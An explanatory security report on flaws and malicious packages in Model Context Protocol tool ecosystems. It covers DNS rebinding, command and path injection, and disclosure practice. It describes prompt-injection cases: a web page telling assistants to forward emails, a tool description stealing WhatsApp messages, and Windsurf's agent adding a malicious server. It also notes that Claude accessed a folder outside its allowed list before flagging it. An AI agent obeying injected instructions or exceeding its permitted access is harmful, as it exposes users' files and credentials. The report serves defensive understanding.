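# Disclosed vulnerabilities and malicious packages in AI agent tool ecosystems, 2025 to 2026

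## How agents connect to tools, and how security failures are recorded

An AI agent is an application in which a language model carries out tasks by taking actions, such as opening files, querying a database, sending an email or running a command. The model itself produces only text. When that text contains a request for an action, the application passes the request to a small program, called a tool, and returns the tool's output to the model. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these exchanges between applications and tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented it as a replacement for the separate custom connectors that developers had been writing for every data source.

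Anthropic's competitors also adopted the standard. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editors Cursor and Visual Studio Code among the adopters. By May 2026, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described MCP as the de facto standard and warned that it had spread faster than its security model had developed.

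Researchers found flaws in legitimate tools, thieves published tools built to steal, companies that run tools for others exposed their customers' data, and attackers exploited some of the flaws. News reports tend to describe all of these in the same alarming terms, although the evidence may be a laboratory demonstration in one case and a list of victims in another.

### Host, client and server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the work among three pieces of software. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. The server is the program that offers tools, and despite the name it often runs on the user's own laptop. The client is a component inside the host that connects it to a server. According to MCP's *Architecture overview*, the host creates one client for each server, so an editor with two servers attached runs two clients.

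The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the specification's July 2026 revision, assigns most security enforcement to the host. The host enforces consent, decides which connections to permit and keeps the full conversation. A server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to see into other servers.

Clients and servers communicate over one of two transports. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes the stdio transport, which is for local use. The client starts the server as a process on the same machine, and they exchange messages, one per line, over that process's standard input and output, so neither needs to listen on the network. In the HTTP transport, defined in the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server runs independently at a web address and can answer many clients, which send each message as a web request.

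The project's documentation uses a weather query as an example. Before the user types anything, the client requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, plain-language description and accepted inputs. The host combines the tools from all its servers into one registry and gives the registry to the model. When the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model compares the question with the descriptions and writes a request for the tool `weather_current`, specifying the city and units. The host intercepts the request and sends it through the client connected to the right server. The server looks up the weather and returns a line of text saying it is 68°F and partly cloudy. The host adds that line to the conversation, and the model uses it to answer the user.

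In the Model Context Protocol, the model chooses which tools to call. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes them as "model-controlled" and says there "SHOULD" always be a human able to refuse a call. Technical standards use "SHOULD" for recommendations and "MUST" for obligations, so a host that never asks the user still conforms.

### Where the trust sits

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, notes that local servers run under the user's identity and inherit access to the user's files and process environment, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends ("SHOULD") but does not require that hosts run local servers in a sandbox, a restricted area with few privileges. Installing a local server without a sandbox takes about as much trust in its author as installing any other program.

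Other machines cannot reach a stdio server directly. A server that a developer runs on a laptop over HTTP loses that protection, because a hostile web page the developer visits can reach it through DNS rebinding. The attacker changes the page's domain name to point to the developer's machine, and the developer's browser then sends the page's requests to the local server. To prevent this, the specification requires HTTP servers to check which website a request came from, but it only recommends that they authenticate the caller.

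A remote server usually holds credentials, such as the token that opens a customer's mailbox or code repository, and may hold them for many customers. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out that it is also a web API, so any program can send it requests, not only AI assistants. According to the NSA, many implementations omit authentication entirely. By May 2026, one internet-scanning company could see more than 21,000 MCP endpoints on the public internet.

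Connecting an agent to a tool also means trusting the tool's text. Tool descriptions and results enter the model's context, the text from which the model works, alongside the user's own words. Servers are kept separate in the messages they exchange with their clients, but their text mixes in the model's context. The NSA cites a demonstration in which a malicious server, using only its tool description, got the client to hand over WhatsApp messages from a second, trusted server. Approval at installation is weak protection against this, since a server can often change its tools later without prompting the user again. The server in the demonstration showed a harmless description at first and switched to the malicious one after its second use.

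### The main types of flaw

Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a web page that contains a sentence telling AI assistants to forward the reader's latest emails to a certain address. An agent with a mail tool may forward them. Programmers can't fix this by correcting a line of code, because the model can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those in the page. Defenders instead limit what the agent can do after it reads untrusted text, or make it ask for approval first.

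Command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery (SSRF) are much older than language models. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) stresses that attackers can exploit such flaws in a server without involving a model.

In command injection, input meant as data runs as a command. For example, an image-conversion tool might insert a file name into a command for the operating system's shell. The shell gives certain punctuation a special meaning, so an attacker can write a file name that ends the intended command and begins another. Developers can prevent this by passing the name as a separate argument and not using the shell. If an attacker can use command injection to run programs of their choice from another machine, the result is remote code execution, the outcome that the highest severity ratings usually describe.

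Path traversal lets a crafted file path reach files outside the permitted folder. For example, a tool with permission to read one project may receive a path that starts in that project, goes up to the parent folder, and then goes down into the folder of private keys. A server that checks only the beginning of the path will open the file. He et al. use one such case to derive the general rule that the check must run on the same fully resolved path that the program will then use.

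In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses that the attacker cannot reach directly. Mohiuddin's draft, submitted to the internet standards body IETF, describes the usual pattern, in which a tool fetches any web address it receives without checking where it leads. The target is often the internal address where a cloud machine gets its own credentials. The server can open that address and may return the contents as though they were a web page. Developers fix the flaw by making the tool refuse private addresses and repeat the check after every redirect.

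Prompt injection can also deliver the older attacks, such as command injection. Outsiders can't send anything directly to a local stdio server, but the model sends it arguments, and the model reads documents that outsiders wrote. He et al. describe how an attacker who can influence a tool's arguments through prompt injection can reach a command injection flaw without using the network connection. Restricting a server to local use is therefore weaker protection for an agent's tools than for most software.

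### Honest flaws and malicious packages

All of these can occur in software whose author meant well. A malicious package, by contrast, is published to harm the people who install it. It may work as advertised while copying passwords in the background. The Model Context Protocol guidance lists a harmful payload inside a server and an insecure server left running on the user's machine as separate threats.

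Users can fix a flawed tool by installing the corrected version, but they have to remove a malicious one and replace every password and key it could have read, on the assumption that these have already been stolen. If an attacker takes over an honest developer's account and publishes one malicious release of a good package, users have to remove that release, install a corrected one, and replace the exposed passwords and keys.

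A vulnerability may never have been exploited, whereas a malicious package is evidence that an attack has already begun, even if it is not known whether anyone was affected.

### How a failure becomes public

Researchers who find a flaw normally practise coordinated disclosure. They tell the developer privately and publish once a fix exists or an agreed period, often 90 days, runs out. The public record therefore omits some flaws that researchers already know about. Padilla followed this procedure after testing 414 internet-facing MCP servers in July 2026. Of the 68 flaws he judged worth reporting, 19 were public when he wrote and 49 were still under embargo.

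For open-source software, the first public notice is often a GitHub advisory. The maintainers draft it privately on GitHub, prepare the fix, and then publish both. The advisory lists the affected and corrected versions so that automated tools can warn projects that use the software. The maintainers can also request a CVE, a numbered public record of one vulnerability that names the product and versions, classifies the flaw, and links to further material. The issuer is a company or agency authorized to assign CVE numbers, and is sometimes the security firm whose researchers found the flaw. CVE coverage of hosted services is patchy because customers have nothing to update when a company repairs its own servers.

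Most malicious packages also have no CVE record, because they contain no flaw to fix. They are listed in separate databases, including the malware section of GitHub's advisory database and the Open Source Security Foundation's malicious-packages collection. Searching only CVE records will miss nearly all of them.

Two other lists record vulnerabilities that have been attacked. The US cybersecurity agency CISA started its known exploited vulnerabilities list in 2021, along with a directive that required federal civilian agencies to fix listed flaws by set dates. Each entry needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, including attacks on a honeypot (a decoy system put online to record what attackers do), but not a published proof of concept or scanning alone. A listing is therefore good evidence that someone attacked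 the flaw, but does not by itself show that an attack succeeded. The security firm VulnCheck keeps a longer list that draws on a wider range of reports.

### Four degrees of evidence

The NSA guidance has a section on "real-world" security issues, which it describes as risks "identified and/or exploited". The section includes the WhatsApp demonstration, although researchers staged it. That description covers a wide range of cases, so it helps to separate them.

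| Degree | What someone has observed | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proof of concept | Researchers show that the flaw can be used | Advisories, CVE records, papers |
| 2. Attack attempts | Real attackers try to use it | Honeypots, network logs, exploited-vulnerability lists |
| 3. Successful compromise | An attacker gets into a real system, or malicious code runs on a real user's machine | Incident investigations |
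| 4. Harm to identified victims | Particular people or organisations lose data, money or service | Victims' own notices, court filings |

Researchers normally build a proof of concept on systems they control, but Padilla probed live servers that belonged to other people. His findings still belong to the first degree because no attacker took part. A malicious package starts at the second degree when its author uploads it. Download counts do not move it to the third, because automated scanners and mirror sites also download packages.

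A high severity score does not move a flaw down the table either. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10, and the number in a CVE record is normally the base score, which depends only on properties of the flaw. Take one that an attacker can reach over the network, with little difficulty and no account, provided the victim takes some action, and that gives complete control beyond the vulnerable program itself. Version 3.1 of the system turns those properties into fixed weights:

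Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.8

Total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability gives an impact score of about 6.0. The formula adds this to the exploitability score, which measures how easy the flaw is to use. It then multiplies the sum by 1.08, because the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable program, and rounds up to 9.6, which is "critical". The calculation doesn't include attacks, compromised machines or victims, so the score would be the same however many attackers had used the flaw, even if none had. CVSS has optional measures for known exploitation, but the base score leaves them out.

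A vulnerability in the connector program mcp-remote has a severity score of 9.6. GCVE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) lists CISA's exploitation assessment as "none", but CISA made that assessment on the day the record was published. By November 2026, the same page also showed a 77% rating from a statistical model that forecasts exploitation over the following 30 days. That rating is a reason to patch quickly, but it doesn't mean anyone has observed an attack.

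A lack of recorded compromises is weak evidence that none occurred. According to the NSA, many MCP implementations keep minimal logs or none. A theft through an agent can also look like normal operation, because an authorised program is using valid credentials to read a file it has permission to read. Such compromises could go unnoticed, and their number is unknown.

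## Reported flaws in MCP developer tools and connection libraries

People who build or connect MCP servers usually rely on some existing code, such as a console for testing servers, a connector for linking them to a host, or an SDK that handles the protocol. In 2025 researchers showed that attackers could run commands on developers' machines through MCP Inspector, a testing console, and mcp-remote, a connector. In April 2026 the Israeli company OX Security argued that the official SDKs were unsafe by design because they start local servers by running whatever command they receive. Anthropic and some security specialists disagreed.

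### MCP Inspector: from a web page to a running program

MCP Inspector is Anthropic's open-source tool for testing MCP servers. Researchers at Tenable, a security company, found a critical flaw in it, and Tenable counted more than 38,000 downloads of the tool a week. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025), Oligo Security's account of the same flaw, notes that following the Python SDK's quickstart guide started Inspector automatically, so some developers ran it without choosing to.

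The developer operates Inspector through a web page. A web page can't start programs on the computer, so Inspector also runs a local proxy that relays the page's requests to the server under test. If that server uses the stdio transport, the page sends the proxy a command with its arguments, and the proxy runs it as a new process to start the server.

Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not check who had sent the command or require a password or token. It would start any program, not only MCP servers. Tenable's researchers tried a command that only waits ten seconds, and the proxy ran it. The flaw is CVE-2025-49596, with a severity score of 9.4.

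An attacker on the same network could send such a request directly, because the proxy listened on all the machine's network interfaces. Lumelsky also found copies of Inspector that anyone on the internet could reach. An attacker outside the network could also send the request through the developer's own browser.

If a developer has Inspector running and opens a malicious web page, a script in the page can send a request to port 6277 on the developer's machine, where Inspector's proxy listens. The request comes from inside the machine, so a firewall at the edge of the network doesn't stop it. Browsers have a same-origin policy that limits what a script from one website can exchange with another address, but a program at that address can waive the limit, and Inspector's proxy waived it for every website. The proxy then runs the attacker's command contained in the request, without the developer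 doing anything beyond opening the page.

### How a website reaches a local port

A computer normally reaches its own programs at 127.0.0.1, also called localhost. A program that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on all the machine's addresses. Nobody should need 0.0.0.0 as a destination, but some systems deliver requests for it to the machine itself. Browser makers had no common standard for requests from public websites to private addresses, and a script could use 0.0.0.0 to get around the controls that did exist. Lumelsky describes this as a 19-year-old weakness that Oligo had publicised in 2024 and that Chromium and Firefox still had in mid-2025.

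DNS rebinding is another way around the same-origin policy. The page's domain name first resolves to the attacker's server, and a script in the page connects to that name. The attacker then points the name at 127.0.0.1 or 0.0.0.0. When the script reconnects, the browser looks up the name again and reaches the victim's own machine.

The same-origin policy compares names and ports, not numeric addresses. Because the name hasn't changed, the browser treats the local proxy as part of the attacker's website. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* reports that the script can then send requests to the proxy as freely as to its own site. Tenable cautions that the technique depends on the victim's browser and operating system. Researchers later reported DNS rebinding flaws in the official SDKs also.

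Anthropic made three changes in version 0.14.1. The proxy now creates a random session token when it starts and rejects any request without it, however the request arrives. It listens only on localhost, so other machines on the network can't connect to it. It also checks which website sent each request and which domain name the request was addressed to. The name check blocks DNS rebinding because a rebound request has the attacker's domain name in its header.

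Anthropic changed who can send commands to Inspector, but the tool still runs any command an authenticated page sends, as a testing tool must. Developers can turn off the authentication token only through a setting whose name begins with "DANGEROUSLY".

Oligo reported the flaw on 18 April 2025, and Anthropic replied that another researcher had already reported it on 26 March. That researcher was presumably Tenable's Rémy Marot, whom GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) credits. GCVE dates the public record to 13 June, eleven weeks after the March report. Tenable later complained that some of the publicity had left out its researchers.

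MCPJam's inspector, a competing product, had the same flaw (CVE-2026-23744). It listened on all network interfaces and had an unauthenticated function that started a process from a command in the request. *HTB* (0xdf, 2026) describes a security training exercise that includes this vulnerability.

### mcp-remote: a sign-in address that starts a program

When companies began to offer MCP servers over the web, many hosts could still use only local ones. The connector mcp-remote let those hosts connect to remote servers. A host such as Claude Desktop starts mcp-remote like an ordinary stdio server, and mcp-remote forwards the host's messages to the remote server. According to JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), Cloudflare, Auth0 and Hugging Face all featured it in their documentation or tutorials.

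JFrog's researchers found the flaw in how mcp-remote handles sign-in. Many remote servers use OAuth, a standard that lets a user log in on a web page and gives the program a token in place of the password. mcp-remote requests the address of the server's sign-in page and opens it in the user's browser. A malicious server can return an address that does not lead to a web page. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 still passed such an address to the operating system's function for opening links, which can also open programs.

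JFrog traced the address, which came from an untrusted server, through the code. The official TypeScript SDK checked that it had the form of an address but accepted types other than web addresses. Code in mcp-remote then passed it to `open`, a general-purpose library for opening files and links, without checking that it began with "http" or "https".

On Windows, `open` inserted the address into a command for PowerShell, a Windows command shell. PowerShell evaluates certain expressions in a command before running it. JFrog demonstrated that an attacker who hid such an expression in the address could run any command with any arguments.

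On macOS and Linux, `open` passed the address to the system's link opener as a separate argument without using a shell, so nothing in the address ran as a command. The attacker could still start a program but had little control over its arguments. This limited the possible harm, because many programs useful to an attacker are harmless until given a file to delete or an address to contact. JFrog warned that further research might produce full control on those systems too.

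The attack worked only if the victim connected to a hostile server, either one that was malicious from the start or a legitimate one that an attacker had taken over. JFrog also describes an attacker on the local network replacing the server's response when a user connects over an unencrypted link. JFrog considers this likely inside companies, where people tend to trust servers on their own network. The project's main maintainer, Glen Maddern, fixed the flaw in version 0.1.16.

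JFrog's account gives no download count. The security blog AI Shield Daily (2026) reports 437,000 downloads, which is evidence that mcp-remote was popular but a poor estimate of how many people were exposed. One developer may download the same package many times, and Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* notes that automated builds add to the total. The total can also be too low as a count of installations, because a company can download a package once and install it on hundreds of laptops. Even a perfect count of installations would include people who only connected to their employer's server over an encrypted link.

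Like mcp-remote, the official MCP Python SDK had a sign-in flaw. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reported that a malicious server could redirect the sign-in exchange and steal credentials from clients built with the SDK. The maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0.

### OX Security's case against the SDKs

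Four researchers at OX Security began examining MCP software in November 2025. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that the work began with GPT Researcher, a research assistant application that let people configure their own stdio server. The researchers found that they could enter their own command in that setting and the application would run it. They then looked for the same weakness in other products.

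OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published on 15 April 2026, examines the part of the official MCP SDKs that starts a local server. An application gives the SDK a command and a list of arguments, and the SDK runs them without first checking that the program is an MCP server. If it isn't, the application gets an error message, but only after the program has run. OX found this behaviour in the official SDKs for every supported language, including Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust, and called it an architectural flaw that every developer inherits.

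OX listed ten products with CVEs and rated nine of the flaws critical. The exception was Upsonic, which it rated high.

| CVE | Product | How an outsider could supply the command | Status in OX's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-65720 | GPT Researcher | Web interface | Reported |
| CVE-2026-30623 | LiteLLM | Configuration from a logged-in user | Patched |
| CVE-2026-30624 | Agent Zero | Web interface, no login | Reported |
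| CVE-2026-30618 | Fay | Web interface, no login | Reported |
| CVE-2026-33224 | Bisheng | Web interface, open registration | Patched |
| CVE-2026-30617 | Langchain-Chatchat | Web interface, no login | Reported |
| CVE-2026-30616 | Jaaz | Web interface, no login | Reported |
| CVE-2026-30625 | Upsonic | Arguments that got around a list of permitted commands | Warning |
| CVE-2026-30615 | Windsurf | Prompt injection | Reported |
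| CVE-2026-26015 | DocsGPT | Altered transport type in a request | Patched |

OX also listed Bisheng's CVE number for Jaaz, so the number for Jaaz here comes from SoftwareSeni, a software company that compiled its own list. Other writers counted a total of fourteen. The blog post *Anthropic Built an RCE Into MCP and Called It "Expected Behavior"* adds earlier flaws in LibreChat, WeKnora, the editor Cursor and MCP Inspector, and attributes them all to the same design decision.

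The best example in OX Security's technical account is Letta, an online platform for building agents. Its web page offered customers only remote servers, but the program behind the page also accepted stdio. The researchers intercepted a request from the browser, changed the server type to stdio and added a command. The command ran on Letta's production machines, where customers should never be able to choose which programs run.

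LangFlow, an IBM-owned framework for building AI applications, had a similar setting and gave a session token to any visitor who asked for one. OX found 915 copies on the public internet, told the maintainers on 11 January 2026, and got a direct acknowledgement on 18 March. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that IBM disclosed two more critical LangFlow flaws on 28 October, neither of which required an account. In one of them, the automatic login still gave anonymous visitors full administrator rights. Earlier fixes had shortened the token's lifetime but had not stopped LangFlow from handing it out.

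OX's report cited more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the researchers found the 7,000 by scanning and extrapolated the 200,000. A machine in either group can be taken over only if its software lets an outsider set the command, and the scan did not establish that. The researchers did run commands on six live services with paying customers. Those services and the products with CVEs are much stronger evidence than the totals.

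### Is running a configured command a vulnerability?

OX asked Anthropic to change the SDKs, and Anthropic declined. VentureBeat found that the only word Anthropic had put on record was "expected". According to OX's account of the correspondence, Anthropic's fuller position was that stdio has a secure default and that developers must check their own inputs. Nine days after OX first contacted it in January 2026, Anthropic updated its security policy to advise using stdio adapters with caution. The researchers replied that the change "didn't fix anything".

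The defence of the SDKs is that stdio exists to start a program on the user's machine, and someone has to name the program. On this view, anyone who can edit the configuration file is already entitled to run commands on that machine. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy applies similar reasoning to servers: a malicious server already has code execution "by virtue of being run", and the stdio transport "is not a sandbox".

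In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, Hirschberg (2026) accepts OX's findings about individual products but disputes that stdio itself is a vulnerability. Hirschberg, chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, lists other developer tools that read a command from a file and run it. Jupyter, which data scientists use to run code in notebooks, has started programs from a very similar file since about 2015. When the package manager npm installs a package, it runs any install command the package's author has included. Hirschberg also thinks OX targeted Anthropic because the name attracts headlines.

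His most useful example is Git, the program developers use to track versions of their code. Git runs scripts from a folder called "hooks", and nobody considers that a flaw. But in 2024, researchers found that a malicious project could write its own script into that folder while a developer was copying the project, and this vulnerability received a CVE.

The same test works for MCP. Cantina, a security firm, holds that a product has a problem once a model, a user's message or a writable file can influence its launch settings. Smimite adds in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that all the affected products are on the host side, where an application decides what to start. OX's own list fits this reading, since every entry names an application that let the wrong person supply the command, and none names an SDK. Inspector also fits, because Anthropic fixed it by controlling who could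 send commands and left it able to run them.

OX reasonably answers that too many teams made the same mistake. Its researchers went through more than 30 disclosures with separate projects. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, told VentureBeat that a failure repeated across so many independent products stops being a developer's error and becomes a "distributed failure mode". Inspector also supports his view, because Anthropic designed the protocol and its own testing tool ran strangers' commands until June 2025.

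The right fix for the SDKs is less clear. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists OX's proposals. The SDKs could start only servers declared in advance in a manifest (a fixed description file), block high-risk programs by default, and require developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using a command that changes at run time. OX also wanted marketplaces to demand signed security manifests from verified developers.

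OX's own tests weaken the case for blocking programs. Flowise, another tool for building agents, already allowed only certain commands, but the researchers got past the restriction in one step. The permitted commands included npx, which downloads and runs other programs. Many users start ordinary MCP servers with npx, including mcp-remote in JFrog's sample configuration. An SDK would have to allow npx to keep those servers working, which would leave it with the same gap as Flowise.

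An SDK receives the command as text, so it can't distinguish one the developer typed from one a stranger sent through a web form. It would have to require the "dangerous mode" flag from everyone who starts a local server, and developers would soon add it out of habit. A manifest looks more promising because it would take the choice of command away from whoever fills in the form, but it would not help if an attacker could change it.

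So the application's developers are mainly responsible for checking, because only they know whether the setting is open to one person on a laptop or to every visitor to a website. The SDK's maintainers can make the danger much clearer than they did before January 2026, but they can't make that judgement for each product.

AI agents complicate this division of labour, because the argument that anyone who can edit the configuration is entitled to run commands depends on a person doing the editing. Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, let the agent edit its own MCP configuration. When OX's researchers placed instructions in a web page, the agent followed them and added a new server, and Windsurf ran the new server's command without asking the user. Hirschberg concedes this point and applies it to every tool on his list, since all their designers assumed that a human would review the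 file. According to a Model Context Protocol proposal on local installation, some hosts also ran commands from "one-click" installers without showing them to the user. The proposal makes clients responsible for preventing this.

### Demonstrations, but no reported attacks

None of these companies reported an attack by anyone other than researchers. Lumelsky's statement that targeting MCP developers is "no longer a theory" refers to Oligo's own demonstration. JFrog describes its result as the first full remote code execution on an MCP user's machine "in a real-world scenario". JFrog used a real program in plausible circumstances, but it supplied the malicious server itself, and its first test command opened the Windows calculator.

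A disclosure of this kind shows that particular versions contain the flaw and that an attacker could exploit it under stated conditions. Other people can check the results for Inspector and mcp-remote because the code is public and the vulnerable versions are known. OX's tests on live services also showed that six companies were running exploitable systems at the time, but not whether anyone else had found the same flaws.

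Publishing a flaw also makes vulnerable copies of the software easier to find. Recorded Future's research team, Insikt Group, wrote a template that lets a common scanning program detect vulnerable copies of Inspector. Such a scan can help both administrators looking for machines that need the update and attackers looking for targets.

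## Reported flaws in file, git and cloud tool servers

Anthropic maintains reference servers for the Model Context Protocol, which people install as working tools and developers read as examples. In 2025, researchers bypassed the settings that should restrict an agent to chosen folders in two of these servers, one for files and one for Git. Other researchers found command injection in a community-built server for Amazon Web Services (AWS). In 2026, one man reported the same server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw to Google, a bank, a database company and two governments. All of these are old types of bug with well-known fixes.

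### The filesystem server's folder limit

The filesystem server lets an agent read, write and list files on the user's machine. The user names the permitted folders during setup, and the server checks every requested path against that list. In *EscapeRoute*, Beber, of the security company Cymulate, describes two ways to bypass this check. He reported both to Anthropic on 30 March 2025.

In the first flaw, CVE-2025-53110, the server accepted any path whose text began with the name of a permitted folder. Suppose that Ana has permitted only `/home/ana/report`:

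| Path the agent requests | Begins with `/home/ana/report`? | File that opens |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/report/draft.txt` | Yes | The same file, inside the folder |
| `/home/ana/report-salaries/2026.csv` | Yes | A file in a neighbouring folder |
| `/home/ana/report/latest.txt`, a link to `/home/ana/private/keys.txt` | Yes | `/home/ana/private/keys.txt` |

The salaries file passes the check because its path starts with the same 16 characters as the path of the permitted folder, even though the file is in a separate folder beside it. Adding a slash to the end of the permitted folder's name would block access to the other folder, but not to `latest.txt`, which is a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location. The link itself is inside Ana's folder, so its path passes any text comparison, and the operating system follows the link only when a program opens it.

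The second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, was in how Anthropic's server handled errors when checking links. The server looked up where a link led and raised an error if the target was outside the permitted folders. But the same error handler also dealt with files that did not exist yet. Such files have no real location to look up, so the handler checked their parent folder instead. When the server rejected `latest.txt`, a link that led outside the permitted folders, the handler treated it as a missing file. It found that the parent folder, `/home/ana/report`, was permitted and approved the original path.

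An attacker still has to get a symbolic link onto the machine. In Beber's demonstration, a user with few privileges created the link, and Claude Desktop followed it while running for a user with more privileges. A link could also arrive in a stranger's project, since Git stores symbolic links together with ordinary files. Beber then used a link to write a macOS settings file that names a program to start at login, and the Calculator opened when the user next logged in. During the tests, Claude rechecked its list of permitted folders and reported a possible "security vulnerability", but only after it had opened a folder outside that list.

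A file server should fully resolve a requested path before checking whether it is allowed. This means making the path absolute, removing any steps up to a parent folder and following every link. The server should resolve the permitted folder the same way, then compare the two paths by whole folder names, so that `report-salaries` isn't mistaken for `report`. It should open the resolved path, not the one the model sent. For a new file, it can resolve and check the parent folder, but it must refuse the request if the check fails. Someone could still replace a folder with a link between the check and the opening, which is a good reason to run the server in a sandbox as well.

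Anthropic fixed both flaws in version 2025.7.1, three months after the report. Beber observed that many users upgraded soon afterwards. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives the link flaw a severity score of 7.3, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-53109* lists CISA's exploitation assessment as "none".

### Three flaws in the git server

Anthropic's git server, `mcp-server-git`, lets an agent inspect and change repositories, the project folders whose history Git tracks. Users can start it with a `--repository` option that names the one repository the agent should work on. In *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, Cyata, which sells security software for AI agents, says its researchers found three flaws by reading the code.

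The option to restrict the server to a configured repository did not work, because the server used the repository path in each tool call without comparing it with the configured path (CVE-2025-68145). An agent could therefore work on any repository the server could reach. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the corrected server resolves both paths, following links, before it compares them.

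Most of the server's tools work only on an existing repository, which gave ordinary folders some protection, but `git_init` could create a repository in any folder (CVE-2025-68143). An attacker could use it to turn a folder of private keys into a repository, then read the keys through the server's normal history and comparison tools. Cyata acknowledges that this only brings the keys into the model's context, so the attacker would need another tool to send them out. The maintainers removed `git_init`. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) dates the removal to version 2025.9.25, about three months before the other two fixes.

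The last flaw, CVE-2025-68144, let an attacker overwrite any file the server had permission to change. When an agent asked to compare two versions of a project, the server passed the agent's text to Git as the name of a version. Git treats text that starts with a hyphen as an option, and one of its options saves the comparison to a file. The comparison was usually empty, so the overwritten file would lose its contents.

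Published records differ on which version users need. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), a copy of the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, recommends 2025.12.17 "when it is released". The maintainers' later advisory and Cyata both give 2025.12.18, so users should check for that version or a newer one.

### From a new repository to a running program

To turn these flaws into code execution, Cyata's researchers needed a way to write files, which Anthropic's filesystem server and many code editors provide. The researchers first considered Git's hook scripts, but a hook needs permission to execute, which neither kind of tool sets. Git's filters don't need that permission. A filter is a command, set in a repository's configuration, that Git passes to the shell when someone stages a file (marks it for the next saved version) or checks one out.

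In the attack, the git server creates a repository in a folder where the filesystem server can write. The filesystem server then adds a script and a Git configuration with a filter that runs it. When the agent stages a file through the git server, Git runs the script.

The missing repository check matters in this attack because the new repository may be outside the one the user configured. The attack doesn't require the overwriting flaw in `git_diff` or any flaw in the filesystem server, since that server only writes where the user has allowed it to.

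An attacker can supply every argument in the chain through prompt injection. Techzine's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in Anthropic's Git MCP server* lists a README file, an issue description and a web page as places where an attacker might put the instructions. The attacker needs no account on the victim's machine and never contacts either server.

Cyata writes that the flaws work "on any configuration out of the box". That is true for reading and overwriting files, but running a program also requires a tool that can write files. The published chain also takes six tool calls. A user whose host asks for approval each time can refuse any of them, but a user who leaves the agent unattended can't. Even a user who reviews each call may not see a reason to refuse, because creating a repository and editing its files looks much like normal programming.

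Removing `git_init` blocks the published attack chain, but Git still supports filters, so an agent that can both edit an existing repository's configuration and stage its files might reach the same result even with fully updated servers. A review of either server alone would miss this problem, so Cyata recommends checking which servers run together.

Anthropic was slow to accept the reports. Cyata submitted the first, about the unchecked paths and `git_init`, on 24 June 2025. Anthropic marked it "informative" the next day, meaning it did not consider it a vulnerability. Cyata reported the overwriting flaw and the code execution on 6 July. Anthropic reopened the case later that month, accepted it in September and assigned the three CVEs on 17 December. Its initial decision seems to have been a misjudgement, because the code execution chain reported in July relied on the unchecked paths it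 had dismissed in June.

### Argument injection, not shell injection

He et al. include all three git flaws in their dataset of MCP vulnerabilities and describe CVE-2025-68144 as shell injection. In their example, an attacker adds shell punctuation after Git's option for saving output, which starts a second program that steals a file.

The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), describes a narrower flaw: Git treats a value as an option and overwrites a file. Docker's *CVE-2025-68144* shows that NIST, the US standards agency, also classified the flaw as a problem with argument delimiters. The code that Cyata published supports both accounts. The server called Git through a Python library that passes each value as a separate argument and by default uses no shell. Git would therefore have treated the extra punctuation in He and colleagues' example as part of a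 file name and would not have started another program.

He and colleagues advise developers to use a library instead of the shell. That is the right fix for command injection, but this server already used a library, and its flaw was that Git could read data as options. The maintainers fixed this by rejecting any value that begins with a hyphen and using Git to check that every other value names a real version.

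He and colleagues list all three git flaws as critical, but INCIBE lists this one at 6.3, or medium. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Cyata attributes the difference to GitHub's move to version 4.0 of the scoring system, which is more granular. Medium seems the better description for a flaw that overwrites files but does not itself run programs.

### Community servers for AWS

`aws-mcp-server`, a server not written by Amazon, lets an agent operate an AWS account through Amazon's command-line program. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5059* (2026) lists the affected package as `aws-mcp`, and PyPI's *aws-mcp* links to a project by a developer who uses the name alexei-led.

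aws-mcp-server kept a list of allowed commands but did not properly validate the caller's text before using it in a system call, so an attacker could run other commands on the server's machine. The Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme run by the security company TrendAI, published this flaw as CVE-2026-5058 in *(0Day) aws-mcp-server Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). It described CVE-2026-5059 in nearly identical words in *(0Day) aws-mcp-server AWS CLI Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). Both have a severity score of 9.8.
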